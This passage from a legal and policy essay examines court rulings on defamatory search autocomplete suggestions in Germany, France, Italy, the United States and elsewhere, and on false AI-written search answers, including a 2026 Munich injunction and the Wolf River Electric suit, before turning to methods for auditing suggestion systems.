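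The bias in the opinion experiments was also very strong. Jakesch and colleagues found that 86% of the full sentences their assistant suggested supported the intended side and 8% were balanced, so at most 6% supported the other side. That is a gap of at least 80 percentage points. If a commercial model with an accidental bias argued for one side 55% of the time and the other side 45%, the gap would be 10 points. If the effect on opinions shrinks in proportion, which nobody has tested, *d* would fall from 0.22 to about 0.03.

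An experiment would need about 20,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, but the 2023 experiment had about 500. If a study of that size found no effect from an ordinary commercial model, it would be weak evidence that there is none. Even a tiny shift could matter if it affected hundreds of millions of people in the same direction.

An accidental bias can still be strong. GPT-4o suggested Christmas first every time, although nobody had told it to. A company can measure this kind of bias by counting what its system suggests to different people, and can correct it without first proving that it changed anyone's mind.

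## Is a search completion a statement, and who makes it?

Most court cases about search completions concern a damaging word beside one name, because defamation law protects the reputations of particular people and companies. Nobody can sue over suggestions that moved public opinion on fracking by a fraction of a point. Judges have reached opposite conclusions in these cases, sometimes within the same court. Hiemstra mentions rulings against Google, but France's highest civil court later sided with Google in a similar case, an appeal court in Tokyo reversed the Japanese ruling, and the Milan court that ruled against Google in 2011 ruled for it two years later.

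Suppose the plumber finds "fraud" suggested after his name and sues the search engine for damages without complaining to it first. He has to persuade the judge that the completion is a statement about him, not just a report that people have searched for those words. He also has to show that the search engine, and not only the searchers, published it, and that the search engine was responsible for it before anyone pointed it out.

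### The German case

*Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), deals with all three questions. The claimants were a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics online and its founder, R.S. In May 2010 he found that when someone typed his name, Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud). He said that he had no connection with Scientology, that he had never been investigated for fraud, and that none of the search results linked him with either.

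The claimants won a temporary injunction the same month, and the completions disappeared after Google's contact in Germany received it. But Google refused to treat the order as a final settlement, so the claimants sued for a permanent injunction and their legal costs. R.S. also asked for compensation.

The claimants lost twice in Cologne. The appeal court thought an ordinary user would take the completions to mean only that other people had searched for those words, or that the words appeared in material Google linked to. Since that was true, R.S. had to put up with the completions. The claimants had submitted a survey of users and asked for an expert opinion poll, but the judges saw no need for a poll because they belonged to the audience.

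The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed about what users think. It reasoned that a search engine offers combinations that many people have searched for, not random words, because experience shows that such combinations often reflect a real connection and help the next person. Users therefore expect a completion to have something to do with the name they typed, or at least consider it possible. On this reading, Google had stated that there was a factual connection between R.S. and Scientology or fraud. It was enough that "fraud" would make readers think of someone taking advantage of others in a blameworthy way, even if they had no precisely defined crime in mind.

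The court also held that the completions were Google's own content, because Google's program had analysed the searches, joined the words together and offered them to users. Google therefore couldn't use the protection that German law gives companies for storing or passing on other people's material.

Google still wasn't liable for every false completion. The court said that developing the software was a lawful business activity, and that insulting combinations arise only because of what some users type. It could blame Google only for taking too few precautions. Having to check every completion in advance would make the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run, although filtering might be necessary and practical for some material, such as child pornography. Under this notice-based liability, a search engine generally has to act only when it learns of a violation, but it must then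 also prevent such violations in future.

The judges assumed that R.S. was telling the truth about Scientology and fraud, because no lower court had decided otherwise, and sent the case back to Cologne. *Google Obliged to Delete "Autocomplete" Entries* (Raab, 2014) reports that R.S. had emailed Google on 4 May 2010 to ask it to delete "Scientology". Nine days later Google replied that the completions were automatic and that it couldn't meet individual requests to change them. In April 2014 the Cologne appeal court granted an injunction against that completion, which had disappeared from the list in 2010. It refused one against "Betrug" ("fraud"), which Google had removed quickly, and awarded no compensation because it didn't think Google was seriously at fault.

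### Does a completion accuse anyone?

Five weeks after the German judgment, France's highest civil court took a very different view in a case about a company called Lyonnaise de garantie. When someone typed "lyonnaise de g", Google's third suggestion was "lyonnaise de garantie escroc" ("escroc" means crook). An appeal court in Paris had treated this as a public insult and awarded the company one euro. The Cour de cassation (2013) quashed that ruling. It held that the pairing came from a process that worked purely automatically and gave random results, so Google hadn't intended to say anything about the company or to give the words any meaning beyond helping people search. It sent the case to an appeal court in Versailles for a new hearing.

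"Random" describes completions poorly, because the list depends on what people search for. That is why Wang and colleagues could buy first place in it. The point about intention is stronger, because nobody at Google had decided to call the company a crook. But this was an insult case under France's press law, and intention doesn't matter everywhere. In its March 2011 order, the Tribunale di Milano ruled against Google while accepting that it had meant no harm. Part of the disagreement between courts is therefore about the law, not about what completions mean.

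The Milan case concerned a businessman who ran courses in finance. Google suggested "truffa" (fraud) and "truffatore" (fraudster) after his name, and didn't remove them when his lawyer complained. Google argued that the search results behind these completions were harmless, so reading them would dispel the suspicion. The judges replied that people see those results only if they care enough to run the search, and everyone else is left with the bad first impression. This explains how low salience can make a completion more harmful. Someone looking for the businessman's address has no reason to investigate the word "fraud", and so never finds out that the results are harmless.

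Google also argued that internet users are perfectly able to interpret what they see, but the judges thought this was true of only a minority. In March 2013, the same court considered completions such as "scam" and "sect" beside the names of two nonprofit associations and their president. This time it found that the average user knows very well that completions come from an algorithm and aren't statements by Google, according to *Google not liable for autocomplete and related searches results, Italian court rules*, an article by the Italian law firm Portolano Cavallo.

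Both findings could be right, because people may know that an algorithm produced the word "fraud" and still call a different plumber. The users Jhaver interviewed saw completions as the output of an opaque system, but the interviews don't show whether they would ignore an accusation from it. An experiment could test this by showing one group the plumber's name with "fraud" and another group his name with "prices", then asking both whether they would hire him. The judges in Milan in 2011 relied instead on common experience, and those in Cologne on their own experience as users.

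In 2012, a court in Pinerolo, near Turin, compared completions with questions. MediaLaws' *A New Italian Decision on Google Suggest and Defamation* describes the case of an entrepreneur whose name Google completed with "arrested" and "under investigation", although neither was true. The judge thought the completions showed only that a number of users had wanted to know whether he had been arrested. But questions can also damage a reputation. If a shop assistant asked every customer who mentioned a local plumber whether they meant the one accused of fraud, the plumber would lose work.

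The choice of reading determines which completions can be false. The following table compares three readings of a completion that adds "fraud" to a person's name.

| What the completion is taken to mean | A convicted fraudster | A prosecutor who handles fraud cases | The plumber, after a false rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people have searched for this | True | True | True |
| There is a factual connection | True | True | False |
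| This person committed fraud | True | False | False |

If a completion means only that others have searched for the words, the plumber can never win, however false the rumour is. The German reading protects him but not the prosecutor, even though some people who see "fraud" after her name will think she committed it. The Milan businessman's situation was a little like hers, because some of the words Google suggested appeared in an article he had written, but the court didn't think this excused Google.

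The German reading fits search companies' promise that completions will be useful. Oddly, it also means that the word "fraud" would imply less about the plumber if the search engine ranked completions so badly that users learned to expect nonsense.

The reading that favours search engines is that a completion means "other people have searched for this". Newer systems also weaken this reading, because some of their completions may be queries that nobody has ever typed, which would make that claim false too.

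### Whose words are they?

In September 2010 a Paris court ruled against Google and its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, because the search box had suggested words such as "rapist" and "satanist" after a man's name. The man was appealing a conviction for corrupting a minor. Deccan Herald's *Google found guilty of defamation* quotes a Google spokeswoman as saying, "Google does not suggest these terms." She presumably meant that the terms came from other users. The court ordered Google to pay one euro in damages and 5,000 euros towards the man's costs, according to The Unruly of Law's *Sacre Bleu! Another European Court Sticks It to Google* (2010), and Google said it would appeal.

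Both sides are partly right, because users supply the words and the search company's formula determines which ones appear and in what order. In the bakery example, a change to the formula put "rats" on the list, although nobody had typed anything different. The company therefore contributed to the accusation by choosing the formula, even if it had never heard of the bakery.

In 2011 the Tribunale di Milano considered a businessman's complaint about a Google search completion. It described Google as a host of other people's material, but said the complaint was instead about a pairing of words produced by a system that Google had designed and adopted for commercial reasons. The judges said that software based on a mathematical formula is neutral only in the abstract, and stops being neutral when it produces an improper pairing. In 2013 the same court described completions as a statistical record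 of users' searches, which Google neither organises nor influences. That description is hard to reconcile with Google's adjustments for location, freshness and policy.

German-speaking courts have mostly followed the Bundesgerichtshof on who authors a completion. Austria's supreme court, the Oberster Gerichtshof, held in *6Ob26/16s* (2016) that completions are the search engine's own content, because a company must answer for an algorithm it has developed. In *goFit* (2018), the Bundesgerichtshof applied the idea to a search box inside an online platform. If the box suggests a company's name based on earlier searches, the platform itself is using that name. In 2026, a court in Munich had to decide whether the same reasoning covers AI answers.

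Treating control as evidence of authorship gives search engines a reason not to filter completions. The Paris appeal court that ruled for Lyonnaise de garantie noted that Google already excluded pornographic, violent and hateful completions and could correct others by hand. A search engine that filtered nothing would have had a stronger defence on this point. The Bundesgerichtshof mostly avoided this problem by basing authorship on the program that connects the words, which every search engine that offers completions must have.

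A court can also order a company to remove completions without deciding who wrote them. SNEP, a French record industry association, wanted Google to stop suggesting words that led people to pirated music. The Cour de cassation (2012) held that the feature provided a means of infringing copyright and that removing the suggestions could help to prevent this. The measure didn't have to be completely effective. A year later, the same chamber ruled for Google in the insult case brought by Lyonnaise de garantie. The two rulings are compatible, because the record companies had only to show that the completions helped people to infringe, while Lyonnaise de garantie had to show that Google had insulted it. Still, French law gave record companies a way to remove the name of a piracy service, while a company that a completion called a crook had a much harder case.

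### Why claimants lose in the United States

In the United States, by contrast, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents an online service from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The Act defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A search engine is therefore protected if a completion came entirely from other people, but not if the search engine helped create it.

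The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey applied this protection to completions in *Obado v. Magedson* (2014). Dennis Obado, who represented himself, sued Google, Yahoo and others for $500 million, mainly for displaying or linking to blog posts that he considered defamatory. He also objected to suggested searches that paired his name with "criminal". The judge dismissed the case. He wrote that suggested search terms indicate only that "other websites and users have connected plaintiff's name with certain terms", so Section 230 still applied. The protection also covered the companies' refusal to remove material after Obado complained.

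The judge took this reasoning from an earlier case about Beverly Stayart, a genealogist and animal rights campaigner. Google had suggested "bev stayart levitra" when she searched for her name. Levitra is a drug for erectile dysfunction. But the earlier case hadn't really decided the point. In *Stayart v. Google Inc.* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin remarked that Section 230 effectively protects search engines from claims about unflattering information created by others. Stayart had tried to avoid this obstacle by claiming that Google was using her name for advertising, and she lost because she hadn't shown any such use. Goldman (2011), in *Google Not Liable for Suggested Vanity Searches*, noticed that the court had mentioned Section 230 and then sidestepped it. The Seventh Circuit upheld her defeat in *Stayart v. Google Inc.* (2013) without mentioning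 Section 230.

These two cases therefore support Google less than they first appear to. Only one short passage applies Section 230 directly to completions, in an opinion mostly about blog posts and ordinary search results.

The reasoning also conflates what a completion means with who provided it. "Others have connected these words" describes the meaning, but the question under Section 230 is who provided the information. Suppose a judge agrees with the Bundesgerichtshof that "fraud" after the plumber's name implies a factual connection. The people who typed those words may not have been accusing him of anything, in which case the accusation came from the search engine. Popyer (2016) makes the related argument that a court could reasonably find that a search engine takes part in the "creation and development" of its completions.

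Google's best answer is that a completion is a neutral tool. In *Goddard v. Google*, a customer complained that Google's software had encouraged dishonest ringtone sellers to add the word "free" to their adverts. The court held that Section 230 applied because the software only offered options that advertisers could accept or reject, according to a case summary by EFF, a digital rights group. Users can also reject completions, but the harm can happen before they do. A keyword suggested to an advertiser can't mislead the public until the advertiser uses it, whereas the completion "fraud" can harm the plumber as soon as a customer sees it.

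### Does the TikTok ruling change this?

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave claimants a new argument in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024). Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after trying to copy a "Blackout Challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended the video on her personal feed. The court held that Section 230 didn't protect the company from her mother's claims about that recommendation.

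The Supreme Court had recently said that the First Amendment protects a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as the platform's own speech. The Third Circuit concluded that the same activity must also be the platform's own speech under Section 230, which shields platforms from liability only for information that others provide. The decision let most of the case continue, but didn't find TikTok liable for the death.

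On a broad reading, *Anderson* undermines *Obado*. A search engine also selects and arranges material that other people wrote, applies its own policies to it and presents the result to someone who didn't ask for it. The Third Circuit covers New Jersey, so a judge there hearing Obado's complaint today would have to take *Anderson* into account.

A narrow reading of the Third Circuit's decision does not cover search completions. The court wrote in a footnote that it reached its conclusion specifically because TikTok's recommendation didn't depend on any particular input from Nylah. If she had found the video by searching, TikTok might have been more like a repository of other people's content. The court also declined to rule on algorithms that respond only to user behavior. A search completion depends on the prefix the user types, and mainly on what earlier users searched for.

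Completions fall between these two situations. The customer typed the plumber's name but not "fraud", so the input explains why the search engine offered a suggestion about him but not why it offered that one. The Third Circuit noted that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive if it applies the platform's own standards, as Google's does when it filters out disparaging completions about named people. The narrow reading seems safer for now, because it matches how the court described its decision. The court also acknowledged that its decision might conflict with those of several other appeal courts, so claimants elsewhere have less to gain from it.

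Even if Section 230 didn't apply, the plumber would have to prove that Google made a false statement about him. An American judge who thought a completion shows only what others searched for would dismiss his claim on that ground. His position would be better if a language model had written the completion, because the search engine would then have trouble naming someone else who provided it.

### When does responsibility begin?

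Critics of the German judgment think that its two main conclusions contradict each other. The Bundesgerichtshof called completions Google's own content, but then applied a rule from its 2011 decision about companies that host other people's blogs, which have to act only after a complaint. A newspaper is normally responsible for a false headline from publication, because the headline is its own. If completions are Google's own content, it isn't obvious why Google should be treated like a blog host.

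The court held that Google's fault, if any, lay in what it failed to prevent, and that the law can demand only reasonable precautions. There is some sense in this, because nobody at a search engine reads each completion before it appears, the way an editor reads a headline, and a false accusation may look exactly like a true one. But notice-based liability is easier to defend as a practical compromise than as a consequence of authorship. A car maker can't inspect every journey, but we still expect it to test the brakes before selling the car, and a search engine could likewise be expected to test its completions before release.

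Courts have chosen several different starting points, and the choice makes a large difference to the person named. Suppose 400 people a month see "fraud" beside the plumber's name. He finds out and complains after three months, the search engine refuses to act, and he gets a court order eight months later.

| When the duty to act begins | Views the search engine must answer for |
|---|---|
| When the completion first appears | 4,400 |
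| When he complains, as in Germany | 3,200, less the time needed to check |
| When a court orders removal, as in Milan in 2013 | 0, if the search engine obeys at once |
| Never, as in *Obado* | 0, and he gets no order |

Notice works better for completions than for the automatic tags and summaries that name people without their knowledge, because people search for their own names. R.S. and Stayart both found the completions that way. A complaint also costs much less than a lawsuit. But it doesn't undo the effect on customers who saw the completion in the first three months, and the plumber may never learn why they went elsewhere.

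It isn't always clear how much a complaint covers. LHR, a German law firm, describes an entrepreneur who asked Google to remove certain completions. Google made some changes, but the completions still appeared if a user typed the letter "b" after the first search word. The Regional Court of Cologne granted an interim injunction. LHR represented the entrepreneur, so this is one side's account, but the problem is plausible because each added letter produces a new list of completions. Synonyms raise a harder question, because if the plumber complains about "fraud", it's unclear whether the search engine must also suppress "fraudster", "scam" and "con man".

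Notice-based liability may also lead to the removal of accurate completions. A search engine that receives a complaint can seldom tell whether the plumber cheated anyone. It may be sued if it keeps a false accusation, but it loses almost nothing by removing a true one. A real fraudster could therefore get an accurate completion removed by sending an email. The harm is limited, since customers can still type the word "fraud" themselves and find the same pages. The Tribunale di Milano similarly said in 2011 that changing or removing the feature wouldn't restrict anyone's freedom to search.

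Judge Paul Matey, who agreed with only part of the decision in the TikTok case, would have moved American law towards the same position. He argued that Section 230 protects a company for hosting other people's videos but not for distributing ones it knows could be harmful. Applied to completions, his view could let the plumber sue once the company had received a complaint. His colleagues said they didn't need to decide the point.

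### How much have the courts settled?

Outside Europe and the United States, the best-known rulings are mostly about whether a case could continue. In Hong Kong, the entertainment magnate Albert Yeung sued Google because its suggestions linked his name with triads, the city's organised crime groups. In 2014 a judge let the case proceed, finding that he had a good arguable case that Google was a publisher, but she didn't decide whether it had defamed him.

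Australia's highest court similarly let a case against Google go ahead in 2018. Milorad Trkulja, a Melbourne man who had been the victim of a shooting, complained that ordinary search results, images and completions associated him with the city's criminal underworld. The court held that the material could have that meaning. In 2012 he had won 200,000 Australian dollars from Google in an earlier case about search results, not completions.

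In 2015, a South Australian judge found Google liable to Janice Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, for failing to act after she complained. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2017. A completion that paired her name with "psychic stalker" was part of the case, but the case was mainly about extracts and links in ordinary search results that led to web pages attacking her.

The Japanese case was only about completions. In April 2013 the Tokyo District Court ordered Google to change completions that associated a man with crimes he hadn't committed and to pay him 300,000 yen, then about $3,100. The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in January 2014.

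| Case | Kind of decision | What it was mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 2010 | Finding against Google by a trial court | Completions |
| Milan, 2011 | Interim order against Google | Completions |
| Pinerolo, 2012 | Interim ruling for Google | Completions |
| Milan, 2013 | Interim ruling for Google | Completions and related searches |
| *Stayart*, 2011–13 | Dismissal, upheld on appeal | Completions, related searches and adverts |
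| Lyonnaise de garantie, 2013 | Ruling against Google quashed and sent for rehearing | Completions |
| R.S., 2013–14 | Injunction against one completion after a full case | Completions |
| Tokyo, 2013–14 | Finding against Google, reversed on appeal | Completions |
| *Obado*, 2014 | Dismissal | Blog posts and ordinary results |
| Yeung, 2014 | Permission to proceed | Completions and related searches |
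| Duffy, 2015–17 | Finding against Google, upheld on appeal | Ordinary results |
| Trkulja, 2018 | Permission to proceed | Ordinary results, images and completions |

The German case is Google's clearest loss over completions alone, and even there the claimants received no compensation. An interim order, like the one in Milan in 2011, can help a claimant by removing the completion quickly, but it is weaker evidence of what the law requires because a judge makes it without a full trial. Counting wins and losses across countries would be misleading, since a claim for insult in France and a claim about advertising in Wisconsin require different proof.

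Bettina Wulff asked a court in Hamburg to ban 43 completions for her name, including ones about escorts and prostitution. The case would have been a prominent test of the German rule, but she and Google settled in January 2015 and Google deleted the completions, so the court never ruled on them.

By then her lawsuit had been in the news, and many people had learned about the completions from it. Such publicity can make the problem worse in a way that publicity about a newspaper libel case doesn't, because people who read about the lawsuit may search for the words the claimant wants removed, and the search engine counts those searches. Stayart's earlier lawsuit against Yahoo over the phrase "bev stayart levitra" also weakened her case against Google. The Seventh Circuit held that it had made the phrase a matter of public interest, which Google was free to display.

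## What changes when a completion leads to an AI-written answer?

Clicking a completion used to lead to a list of links, but on Google it now often leads to an AI answer above them. If a completion hints that someone did something wrong, a false answer can turn that vague suspicion into a detailed accusation.

The Milan judges pointed out in 2011 that harmless search results can't reassure people who never run the search. An AI answer can also mislead people who do run it. Suppose one in ten of the plumber's potential customers clicks "fraud" after his name. If they get links, they find his website, some reviews and no sign of fraud. If they get an AI answer that wrongly says he committed fraud, the customers who checked may end up more convinced of it than those who didn't.

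An accurate AI answer could also clear the plumber's name faster than links would. Suppose that out of 100 people who click, 30 would still be suspicious after looking through the links, 10 after an accurate answer and 90 after a false one. With these invented numbers, AI answers leave fewer people suspicious on average as long as less than a quarter of them are false. But if the answer about the plumber is false, 90 people would suspect him instead of 30.

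### From "scam" to "Yes" in Munich

A German case shows the whole chain. Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publishing house. In its judgment of 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) describes how a search for the shop could go wrong:

1. A user typed the shop's name, and the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam).
2. The user accepted the suggestion, so the query became the shop's name plus "scam".
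3. Google's AI wrote an answer that began "Yes" and went on to claim that the shop was known for dubious business practices.
4. The answer listed supposed features of the scam, such as tricking customers into subscriptions and changing names to avoid detection.
5. It ended with advice, including not to pay unjustified demands and to be extremely careful.

The user in this example never asked a question, but the AI answered "Yes", confirming the query as if it were one. The first source Google listed, a law firm's warning about other companies, didn't mention the publisher. The AI had apparently confused the publisher with those companies, one of which had a similar name.

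The judgment doesn't explain why "scam" became a completion. Google pointed to reviews by customers who had paid for subscriptions they didn't receive, and some of those customers may have searched for the word. Other searchers may have been looking for the company with the similar name. Either way, the completion could have accurately reflected real searches and still led people to a false answer.

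The publishing house and its subsidiary emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar answer. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

By the time of the judgment, the answer had changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. Google argued that this removed the need for an injunction, but the court disagreed because Google's algorithms could produce the old claims again. A search engine can block the word "scam" from completions of a name, but an AI answer can contain the same accusation in many different wordings. The publishers' searches on 20 and 26 January had already produced two different versions.

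The court banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. It allowed the claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collection company, because this wouldn't seriously damage their reputation and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false.

### Why the court was stricter about the answer

Google wanted the Munich court to treat the AI answer like a search result or a completion. Under the 2013 German ruling, a search engine is liable for a completion only once it has been notified of a violation. A later ruling on ordinary search results also requires the violation to be obvious at first glance. The Munich court gave several reasons for not extending this treatment to AI answers.

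One difference is that an AI answer replies to a question, while a completion only suggests one. The Munich answer contained statements that appeared in none of its sources, arranged under headings that Google's AI had chosen. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because under the 2013 ruling a completion implies a factual connection between a person and a word, so German law already treats it as more than a question.

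The court also thought that Google could check an AI answer by comparing it with the web pages behind it, without contacting anyone who wrote them. This is the most convincing reason to treat answers and completions differently, because a completion has no source text to compare it with. Comparing the AI answer with its sources would have shown that the law firm's warning was about somebody else.

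But comparing the answer with its sources might not have been enough to avoid the injunction. Some of the claims, for example that nobody at the company answered the phone, may have come from customer reviews. The court held that Google had made these claims its own by rewriting them, so it had to show they were true. Reviews by unknown users weren't enough evidence. A search company would need to judge how reliable its sources are, which is much harder than checking whether it has summarised them correctly.

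Another reason was that the publishers had nobody else to sue. The people who wrote the web pages hadn't made the false claims, so if Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim of a less obvious one would have no remedy. This argument applies to completions too, because the plumber can't realistically sue hundreds of people for typing "fraud" after his name. It therefore works better as an argument against the "obvious violations" limit than as a way to distinguish answers from completions.

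Finally, the court thought people didn't need AI answers to use the internet, since the links already help them find what they need. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, thinks the search engine's special protection depends on this point. If so, the same reasoning could eventually count against completions, because people can search without those too.

Google's lawyers said users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court replied that being able to check a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. It compared the AI answer to a newspaper headline, which the publisher is responsible for even if the article corrects it. It added that an AI answer would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Apple's warning about its news summaries has the same problem.

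### What the judgment leaves open

The court didn't decide whether Google may suggest "scam" after the shop's name. The publishers had sued over the answers, and the judges stated that the completion wasn't at issue, so the injunction doesn't require Google to remove it. Even if Google corrects every answer, people who never click the completion could still see "scam" beside the name. The publishers could complain about the completion separately under the 2013 rule, but a court would have to decide whether the word implies a false connection or only reflects customers' complaints.

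The judgment also leaves some doubt about when Google's responsibility for an AI answer begins. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), by the German law firm SKW Schwarz, concludes that the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the content itself, which would suggest liability from the moment the answer appears. The court refused Google the protection that search engines normally have until someone complains, but it also remarked that a duty to check the answer might arise only after a complaint. It didn't need to settle this, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form.

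The decision was interim, and the court relied partly on a sworn statement that the publishers had no connection with the other companies. Google announced in June that it would appeal, as Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*. There is no sign yet of a decision on the appeal, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* lists the injunction as in force.

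Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about AI answers that named cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz points out that those answers stayed close to the ordinary search results and linked each statement to one of them. The two decisions are compatible because they concern different laws and the Munich answer went well beyond its sources. Vetrugno expects Germany's highest civil court to address responsibility for AI output in an unfair competition case from Hamm.

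### The lawsuit that didn't exist

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over both search completions and AI answers. Its allegations are in the complaint attached to its *Summons* (2025), and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

Wolf River alleges that around 2 September 2024 its employees found a Google AI answer stating that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies and lenders, but never Wolf River. The answer cited four sources, including the attorney general's press release and a local news report. According to the complaint, neither of those two mentions Wolf River, and none of the four mentions a lawsuit against it.

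The complaint also lists completions that Google allegedly offered to people who searched for the company. Several of these completions led to different versions of the false story.

| Completion after "Wolf River Electric" | Alleged claim in the AI answer |
|---|---|
| lawsuit | The attorney general sued the company in 2022, along with other solar companies |
| lawsuit Minnesota settlement | The state sued it as a solar lender and has recovered over $300,000 for consumers from installers and lenders |
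| lawsuit update today | The lawsuit dates from April 2022 and is still going on |
| sued by attorney general | The lawsuit dates from March 2024 and is about hidden fees and other deceptive practices |

The answers contradict one another about the date, but each fits its query. The query about a settlement led to an answer about money for consumers, and the one about an update led to one about a continuing case. This suggests that the wording of a completion can influence which false claims appear in the AI's answer. The evidence is weak, though, because Wolf River chose the examples and the complaint doesn't include an answer to a search for the company's name alone.

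Wolf River describes several lost deals from March 2025. One customer cancelled a $39,680 contract after mentioning lawsuits that appeared when he searched for the company. Another cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had told them the claims were false. A nonprofit dropped two projects worth about $174,000 together. These cancellations total roughly $364,000. Another person turned down a $26,400 proposal.

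It is hard to tell how much of this loss the completions caused. One worried customer sent Wolf River a screenshot of an AI answer, so at least some people read those answers. The customer who mentioned "lawsuits" might have read an answer or only seen the completions. Wolf River has also claimed losses of $24.7 million for 2024, but the deals described in the complaint are all from 2025.

### Did the completions cause the false answers?

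The completions could have caused the false answers, because fewer people would have run the searches that produced those answers without the completions. If someone searches for a company's name and "lawsuit", the search engine looks for pages about lawsuits. When none exists for that company, it may find pages about similar companies, and the AI may then combine those pages into one story.

The false answers could also have caused the completions. People who read that the state was suing their solar installer had good reason to search for "lawsuit update today". If enough of them did, Google would have had real searches to base that completion on. Wolf River seems to favour this explanation, because it alleges that Google's search engine "propagates" the false information it has published.

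Both could be true, and if so, the feedback loop described earlier becomes harder to stop. A rumour that depends on clicks can fade once people lose interest, but an AI answer gives each new reader a reason to search. Readers can also repeat the claim elsewhere. Wolf River alleges that a Reddit user repeated the story of the lawsuit in February 2025, and a post like that could become a source for later AI answers.

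The completions and the AI's false answers may also have had a common cause. News about the real lawsuits may have led customers of many solar companies to check whether their own installer was involved. Those searches could have produced the completions, and the same news reports could have given the AI the material for its false answers.

The order of events would help distinguish these explanations, but the complaint gives an approximate date only for the first false answer that employees found, not for the first completion. It also includes Google web addresses, which often record what a person typed before choosing a suggestion. For the first answer in the complaint, the person had apparently typed only "wolf river" before the query became "wolf river electric lawsuit". This suggests that they reached the false answer through a completion, although a browser can also suggest searches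 from a person's own history.

The address for "sued by attorney general" suggests the opposite, because the person had apparently typed everything except "general". This completion may have appeared only to people who had already typed most of the accusation. Google's logs could show when each completion and answer first appeared and how many people clicked from a completion to an answer.

### Where the American cases stand

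Google has said that mistakes can happen with any new technology and that it "acted quickly to fix" this one, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. But a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the false claim on 11 November 2025.

Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court on 9 January 2026. That decision was only about procedure, and no ruling on the defamation claims appears to have followed.

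When the case does proceed, a court could hold Google responsible for the AI-written answer but not for the completion that led to it. Wolf River argues that Google created the false statements itself, so Section 230's protection for other people's content would not apply. That argument is much stronger for an AI-written paragraph than for a completion that repeats what people have searched for.

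Two other American cases are about AI-written statements. In Delaware, a conservative activist sued Google over false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to dismiss his claim. None of the 22 AI outputs she lists is a search completion. In Illinois, James Keene, an author who says he is a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI answers falsely described him as serving a life sentence. A judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint of 14 October and does not mention any completions.

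## How can outsiders audit a suggestion system?

Google's logs could show whether the completions about Wolf River or the false answers came first, but outside researchers rarely see such logs. They can instead run a suggestion audit, submitting many prefixes or other inputs and analysing the suggestions. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) points out that most audits of online platforms infer how a system behaves from its outputs. This method works well for finding out what users see, but much less well for explaining why they see it.

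### The steps of an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a search engine suggests more accusations about plumbers than about dentists. The audit could go like this:

1. Draw 200 names at random from a register of each profession, so that the sample isn't limited to people who have been in the news.
2. Turn each name into the same few prefixes, such as the name alone, "is [name]" and "[name] reviews".
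3. Enter the prefixes in a browser with no account, cookies or search history, always from the same place and in the same language.
4. Repeat this every day for several weeks.
5. Ask at least two people to label each completion as an accusation or not, without telling them which profession it came from.
6. Compare the share of plumbers and dentists with at least one accusation, and work out how easily chance could have produced the difference.

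Researchers usually collect suggestions automatically. *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* used a program to collect Google's completions for 793 politicians' names twice a day for 23 months, through connections in ten European countries. This produced more than 46 million completions.

Audits of suggestions about social groups need query templates as well as group names. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024) uses twelve openings from earlier research on search engines, such as "Why do" and "How should", and adds a group to each. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021) uses prefixes chosen to imply a stereotype, for 382 groups on three search engines. Such prefixes are efficient for collecting stereotypes, but they can't show how often ordinary users come across them.

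### Turning completions into new prefixes

An auditor gets at most about ten completions from a single prefix. In *Auditing Autocomplete* (2019), Ronald Robertson and three colleagues collected more by entering each completion as a new prefix and repeating this with the results. They called the method recursive algorithm interrogation.

The web page for *suggests*, a free tool that Robertson published under the name gitronald, gives an example that starts from "abortion". In May 2019, Google's completions included "abortion statistics" and "abortion movie". Later rounds reached "statistics on abortion uk", "who played the abortion doctor in the movie unplanned" and "cast of unplanned wedding", the last of which probably has nothing to do with abortion.

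Auditors can map suggestions as a network by linking each prefix to its completions. Users can reach some completions from many prefixes and others from only one, so an accusation that many prefixes lead to is probably more harmful. Robertson's team used this method to compare Google with Bing and found that Google offered more completions and a wider variety of them.

### An audit of German politicians

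Haak and Schaer (2022) used the method in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* to test whether Google suggests different topics for different kinds of politician. Their sample of 55 leading German politicians, 35 of them men, included federal ministers, state premiers, party leaders and some of their predecessors.

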